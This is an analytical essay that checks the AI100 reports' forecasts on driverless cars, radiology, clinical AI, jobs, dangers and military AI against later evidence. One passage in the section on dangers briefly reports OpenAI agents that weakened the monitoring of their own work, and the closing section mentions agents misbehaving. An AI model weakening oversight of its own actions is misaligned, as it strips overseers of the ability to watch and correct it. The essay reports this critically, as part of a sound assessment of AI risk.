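The panel expected self-driving cars to reshape cities, with fewer cars, longer commutes and no more jams. Car ownership has hardly changed. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, about 9 percent of US households had no vehicle in 2016, compared with about 8 percent in the early 2020s. Even a small fall in ownership would count as "fewer cars", though, and that is still possible by 2030 in cities with many robotaxis.

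The panel was right that people would live further from work, but it expected better cars to be the reason. The cause was remote work after the pandemic, not driverless cars. Akan, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *Americans Now Live Farther from Their Employers*, used payroll records to show that the average distance between home and employer rose from about 10 miles in 2019 to 27 in 2023.

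The panel's forecasts for traffic were inconsistent. In the overview of the AI100 report, it predicted that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete within fifteen years. It was more cautious in the transport chapter, calling the effect "hard to predict" because shared cars might reduce total driving, but empty cars and longer trips might increase it.

The chapter has held up better. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before, while total miles rose 18 percent and rides fell 3 percent. Some of that may be temporary, as Waymo was adding cars and preparing new areas. But taxis that drive nearly half their miles empty are unlikely to solve congestion. Researchers at Texas A&M, who have measured American traffic for decades, estimated that the average commuter lost a record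 63 hours to congestion in 2024. The outlook for 2030 can be judged now because nobody can replace enough of the country's cars in four years to eliminate traffic jams.

### New kinds of vehicle, and trucks

The panel thought vehicles that "look and function differently" were unlikely to be in wide use by 2030. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, August 2026) describes Waymo's newest model, a van. Amazon's Zoox has gone further with a purpose-built robotaxi in Las Vegas, whose shape eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* likens to a toaster on wheels. Los Angeles is preparing flying taxis for the 2028 Olympics, El Español reports. None of these is widely adopted, so the forecast has held so far, with four years left.

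Driverless trucks are much further behind. Aurora launched driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025. It had five trucks operating that autumn, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). By January 2026 they had covered more than 250,000 miles, and Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* set a target of more than 200 trucks by the end of the year. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) was still promising "hundreds". The panel wrote only that "we will see" self-driving trucks, and they are now on the road, but Aurora has yet to deploy them in the large numbers it plans.

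### Reading scans

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. The AI100 panel, by contrast, wrote that the next fifteen years "will probably not bring fully automated radiology", though AI might sort images by urgency or give a second opinion. It saw that judging whether a slightly darker smudge in a liver might be a tumour is usually harder than recognising the liver, and regulators are strict about who or what makes that judgement.

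The panel has been right about radiologists so far. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay had reached $520,000. The forecast runs to 2030, and AI is improving fast, so it could still prove wrong.

Regulation turned out to be less of a barrier than the panel feared when it complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was slow to approve diagnostic software. By the middle of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. One system, authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the picture. The total is weak evidence of benefit to patients, because makers seldom had to run a trial. Most only had to show that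 their device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

A large Swedish trial called MASAI provides better evidence. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with the highest, aided by the AI's marks on suspicious spots.

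Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, with 44 percent fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. Some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that a radiologist missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* (2026) that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse, which it did.

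The panel reasoned in 2016 that the case for buying AI was "not yet compelling" because a radiologist would still have to look at the images. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every image and the AI still removed nearly half the work. It is doubtful how much of that saving would carry over to a North American city, because American clinics usually have only one radiologist read a mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. The trial also did not measure cost. The forecast of faster and more cost-effective imaging is therefore only partly borne out.

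### Records, notes and old age

The panel expected a lot from medical records. If AI could learn from the histories of millions of patients, a doctor might find "patients like mine" and see which treatments had worked for them. The panel named the obstacles as privacy law, hospitals that could not pool data, clumsy records software and doctors' lack of trust. Most of its statements about medical records are conditional or describe only what could happen, so they can't be checked against events.

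Doctors first took up AI for paperwork. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects. The panel came close to predicting this when it wrote of assistants that could support "free-form dialogue", but it didn't identify paperwork as the first use. Scribes also avoid the obstacle that most worried the panel, the need to pool records from many hospitals, because developers can build them on language models trained on general text.

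In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who used AI at work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. Common uses included notes and other documentation. The time saved on documentation is modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, who were randomly assigned to one of two AI note-taking tools or to neither. One tool cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference.

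For older people, the panel predicted an "explosion" of low-cost sensors, better hearing aids and machines that would help with daily life. The small devices are now available. Smartwatches can detect a fall and call for help, Americans have been able to buy hearing aids without a prescription since 2022, and in 2024 the FDA authorised software that lets a pair of earbuds work as hearing aids. The panel said that help with dressing or using the toilet would depend on robots becoming more dexterous, and household robots are still poor at chores.

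The panel also expected automated transport to keep older people independent. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the head of a San Diego seniors' charity praises the service for doing this. The claim is plausible, but a testimonial on a company blog is weak evidence, and older people in most cities can't use the service.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Employment and Workplace*, the report's chapter on work, predicted that AI would likely replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and that change would come gradually, "often without a sharp transition". The panel thought it highly unlikely that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation, but that in the long run many people might find their labour worth too little to live on.

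Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist on the panel, later produced some of the strongest evidence of early harm to jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which he wrote with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare employment by workers' age and by how much of their occupation's work AI can do. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20 percent below its peak. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

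Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped when interest rates rose. They compared workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of a bad year for the whole company, and left out technology firms in one test. The pattern remained. It appeared mainly where people use AI to automate work, and much less where they use it to assist them. Still, this is not an experiment, and a firm that is cutting back for other reasons may cut its beginners first.

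Economists who look at the whole workforce find much smaller effects. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab (*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, 2025) found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but they did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs.

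These findings are more compatible than the headlines suggest, because workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force and could be in real trouble without moving the national figures. The difference between tasks and jobs also matters less for beginners. A senior programmer spends the time on other work when AI takes over a third of their tasks, but a firm may not hire a beginner if AI can do most of the beginner's work, and the statistics would not record this as a lost job. The panel's forecast therefore holds for experienced workers but looks doubtful for new ones.

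The national figures so far are consistent with gradual change. But the Danish data come from a time when people mostly used AI through chat, and agents that can complete a week's work have existed for only months. The forecast runs to 2030, so these studies can't show whether it is right.

### The drivers who kept their jobs

The overview of the 2016 report gave taxi and truck drivers as its examples of people AI was "poised to replace". About two million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living, while Aurora hoped to have a little over 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Taxi drivers face serious competition from driverless cars in San Francisco, but not in most North American cities. If "poised" meant "soon", the forecast was wrong about the timing.

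In the employment chapter, the panel added that radiologists and gardeners, as well as truck drivers, "may be affected". It did not mention software developers or customer-service staff, two of the groups in which Brynjolfsson and his colleagues saw young workers' employment fall first. The panel saw that AI was "creeping into" professional work and that office workers might one day be displaced, as factory workers had been. But its examples tended to involve driving and other physical work, where a machine needs expensive hardware and a mistake can kill someone. A company can give a language model that writes code to every employee at once, without needing vehicles or a permit.

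One of the panel's examples came close to the pattern that the payroll data later suggested, in which beginners lose their tasks first. The panel observed that software had already automated parts of first-year lawyers' work. But young lawyers had not suffered by the middle of the decade. More than nine in ten of the Americans who finished law school in 2024 found work, a record.

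## What did the 2021 and 2026 reports change?

The later AI100 panels gave up the first panel's optimism about self-driving cars, wrote much more about harm, and covered military AI, which the first panel had left out. They wrote much the same about healthcare and jobs. Some of the changes follow from events, and others from the Standing Committee's decision to ask different people different questions.

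### Questions meant to last a century

AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), had 17 authors, led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman discussed critics' complaints that the first report lacked diverse perspectives. In response, the Standing Committee grew from seven members to thirteen, adding more expertise in ethics and the social sciences. It also asked researchers around the world to propose workshops and chose two from more than 100 submissions. One examined the use of AI to predict what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other was about AI in care work.

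The committee wanted later panels to compare their findings. Horvitz had observed that it takes at least two points to define a line, so the committee wrote twelve "standing questions" for every future panel to answer. These questions include the most pressing dangers of AI, the prospects for more general AI, and what governments should do. The workshops supplied two further questions. Stone, who had succeeded Grosz as committee chair, hoped later panels would use the report as a template, according to Brown University (2021).

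Grosz's role in this is unclear. She did not write the answers to the standing questions, but she may well have helped choose the questions. The committee wrote the charge in 2019, which was also the year she left, according to her own record.

The 2021 panel also annotated the 2016 report with notes that appear when a reader points at a passage in the online version. Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021) summarized these notes in *Annotations on the 2016 Report*. They observed that the first panel had often balanced a possible harm with an abstract description of a better future, to be reached "through careful deployment". By 2021, they wrote, many of the harms were "no longer hypothetical", and better technology alone would not solve them. They traced the change through the two panels' use of words such as "bias", "privacy" and "safety".

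The criticism is fair. In its chapter on public safety, for instance, the 2016 panel worried that crime-prediction software would be biased, then suggested that well-deployed tools might reduce human bias. But the summary compares only the two panels' concerns and language, and doesn't mark any of the 2016 forecasts right or wrong. Readers have to look for that in the second panel's answers.

### What the second panel took back

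| Subject | The 2021 panel's answer | What happened to the 2016 view |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Misuse and overuse of AI are already causing harm | Softened |
| General AI | Still far off, but systems are becoming more general | Softened |
| Self-driving cars | Rapid progress has not come | Withdrawn |
| Healthcare | Image-reading tools are on the market, and some rival specialists | Kept, with more attention to bias |
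| Jobs | No large effect on the economy so far | Kept |

The 2021 report was bluntest about cars. It said that the optimistic predictions of five years earlier "have failed to materialize", because driving demands exceptional safety in complicated surroundings and had proved harder and more expensive than people expected. It noted that driverless cars were running in a few places, such as Phoenix, where the weather and roads are easy. This correction was right about the five years it covered. Driverless cars have since spread to 15 American cities.

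The second panel reported that AI for reading medical images had moved from universities into commercial products. Some of these tools matched expert radiologists and pathologists, and they could take over tedious work such as counting dividing cells in a tumour sample. This fits the first panel's picture of software assisting a specialist. The second panel added a warning about discrimination, for which there was strong new evidence. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from about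 18 to 47 percent.

On jobs, the panel concluded that AI had not yet had large effects on the economy as a whole, perhaps because only narrow parts of the economy used it much. The panel thought AI had played only a small role in rising inequality, because most of the increase came before companies adopted AI.

Five years later the third panel reached a similar conclusion. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel found that AI's economic effect does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". That finding concerns what the rest of the economy gains from using AI. The panel also found that investment in AI is propping up parts of the American economy, since the money companies spend on building data centres and buying chips counts toward national output as soon as they spend it. Because this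 investment can be large even when the gains from using AI are small, the panel also reported fears of a financial bubble.

National totals can also hide the losses among young workers in the payroll data. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the third report, describes the evidence about AI's effects on work as "contested", which is reasonable.

### From bias to science fiction

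The 2016 panel had told the public that AI was no imminent threat to humankind. The 2021 panel neither repeated nor retracted this in its discussion of the most pressing dangers, which focused on problems that already existed. It warned of "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can fix any problem when it is only a tool, and of treating an algorithm's output as neutral when the data behind it record past discrimination. It also warned about disinformation, bias in medicine, and statistical predictions in criminal justice. GeekWire highlighted the fake images and videos known as deepfakes, bots that manipulate opinion, and systems that invade privacy by combining data from several sources.

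Littman said the emphasis had changed because AI had left the laboratory and was now affecting people's lives. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on the panel, contrasted the first report's brief treatment of risk with the greater concern in the second in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*.

The 2021 report's warning about deepfakes, which it included in a list of risks, has held up well. One of the twelve main findings of the third report, published in 2026, is that AI-generated pictures, sound and video have already ended the assumption that recordings can be trusted as evidence (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

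The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, led its twelve authors. They answered the twelve standing questions again and added two longer studies. Their best-known finding about danger is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention.

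That sentence brings back the kind of risk the first panel had dismissed and the second had mostly passed over. Its wording is cautious, and because a risk can emerge long before it does serious damage, it doesn't contradict the first panel's claim about 2016. It does conflict with that panel's reassuring tone, since the panel mentioned runaway machines mainly to tell readers that they belonged in films.

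The panel considered cybersecurity one of the main fields in which people misuse AI, and thought that capable systems might also do damage there themselves. When a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, the remedy is largely policing and better defences. An AI agent that does damage no one asked for is closer to what Dafoe and Russell worried about in 2016. The OpenAI agents that weakened the monitoring of their own work are a mild example of this. The panel treated misuse as an established risk and harm by AI systems themselves as a possibility, which matches the evidence.

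The third panel also found that AI is changing billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and use it. The first panel had mainly treated the public as needing accurate information so that they would not fear AI.

### The transformer and the missed forecast

The second panel discussed the technology that would later make its report out of date. AIhub's *One hundred year study on artificial intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) lists the topics under the panel's question on general AI. The first is self-supervised learning using the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its training material, usually words, so nobody has to label the material by hand. The panel also covered attempts to make reinforcement learning more general, and the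 lack of common sense in AI systems.

The second panel improved on the 2016 view, in which engineers built each application separately, by recognizing that a model trained on one broad task could be reused for many others. But it still thought fully general AI was far away, and it did not foresee how much more capable the same kind of model would become with more data and computing power. ChatGPT appeared 14 months after the panel's report. Wooldridge, whom Constantin quotes, said that since 2021 general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality".

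In 2021, the second panel listed independent mathematical discovery among AI's open grand challenges. By 2026, the third panel counted mathematics, along with software and the creative industries, among the fields that AI was already transforming, although people had thought them beyond its reach. The panel also predicted that fundamental change would probably soon come to other fields where people think they are immune, according to idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), a German press release on the report.

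The third panel concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026. Forecasts made a month before the second report came out are good evidence for this. In August 2021, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict how future models would score on several tests. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50 percent.

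"Few" is still the right word, because the evidence for scaling was public. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) had shown that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Anyone could extend the curve to estimate a larger model's error rate, but not to determine what the model would be able to do at that rate, such as write a working program. An expert who accepted the curve in 2021 could therefore still be surprised by ChatGPT.

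According to HAI, Wooldridge ended his Stanford talk by asking why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. The question is awkward for AI100, whose main claim to authority is that insiders write its reports. Insiders know which problems their colleagues have failed to solve for decades, and that knowledge misleads them when a new method gets around those problems. Most outsiders also underestimated scaling, so this doesn't show that outsiders do better.

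The third panel found that scaling is running short of good new data and affordable computing power. It expects progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and models that reason longer before answering. It also warned readers that its report would be out of date before they read it, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the present pace continues. That warning makes the forecast about scaling harder to rely on.

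### Military AI

The 2016 report covered no military uses because its subject was life in a city. The 2021 panel included them in a limited way, using lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human action, as a case study in its answer about government. In their notes on the first report, Littman and colleagues wrote that countries had come to treat AI as a matter of national security and that feelings about military work were influencing what some researchers chose to study. They also wrote that American defence spending had helped produce some of the most important recent advances. The preface to the 2021 report described opinions on the subject as still developing.

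In 2026 military AI became one of the twelve main findings. The panel wrote that it had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts". The first half of that description is harder to defend than the second, because military AI already existed when the first two panels wrote, though it was far less common than it is now. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on enemy radar without an operator choosing the target, dates from the 1990s. The Pentagon began using machine learning to analyse drone video in 2017, and thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in the project the following year.

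Lethal autonomous weapons have now reportedly been used against civilians in the war in Ukraine. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian drone attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and calls it the first reported case. The drones were flying entirely outside their operators' control, using AI that the Russians had trained to find fuel canisters, and had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all.

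The word "against" is open to dispute, because Moffett also says that the civilians were not the target. The case is still disturbing, because someone decided in advance that every fuel canister was a legitimate target, and once the drones were in the air nobody could stop them when people came near. Moffett thinks that decision probably amounts to a war crime. A human pilot might have killed the same three people by accident, but could also have turned away.

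AI can cause harm in war without controlling a weapon. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026 after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A single unnamed source told CNN that the error "almost started a war". The incident is the sort of failure that Grosz had warned about in civilian products, in which people trust a system to understand more than it does.

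None of the three reports makes a forecast about military AI that can be checked against these events. The first panel had no opportunity to make one because Grosz's committee, for a practical reason, left the subject out of the panel's charge. Governments and researchers were already arguing about it. In July 2015, the summer the committee wrote the charge, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Because of the omission, the most widely read AI100 report gave the public no guidance on military AI.

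### New events or new authors?

Of the changes between the 2016 and 2021 reports, the greater attention to harm is the hardest to explain by events alone, because some of the harms were on record before the first report appeared. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that a Florida county used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly marked 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The company behind the score disputed the analysis, and a long argument followed over what fairness should mean. A panel with more sociologists and lawyers might have given such cases more space in 2016.

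The questions changed too. The 2016 panel had to describe likely advances in AI and their effects in eight areas of city life. The 2021 panel had to name the most pressing dangers of AI, so it would have listed dangers whatever the state of the world. The focus also widened from North American cities to societies everywhere. The roboticist Julie Shah was the only member of the 2016 panel who also served on the 2021 panel.

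Panel membership probably also affected the treatment of weapons. The 2021 panel included Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, and Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. Walsh returned for the 2026 report.

Comparing 2021 with 2026 is more informative, because both panels answered the same twelve questions. Most of the authors were again different, which could still explain a change of opinion. That explanation is weak for general-purpose AI, because millions of people were using such tools every day by 2026 but not in 2021, and any competent panel would have reported this. It is equally weak for the withdrawal of the forecast about cars, since anyone in 2021 could see that the cars had not arrived.

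The finding about science-fiction risks depends more on judgement. The incidents of agents misbehaving are new, but the panel interpreted them as early signs of something worse. A different panel might have treated them as ordinary software security problems, as Gebru and Bender do. AI100 plans to put the standing questions to a new panel every five years, so the next panel, due to report around 2031, can compare its answer on danger with two earlier ones.
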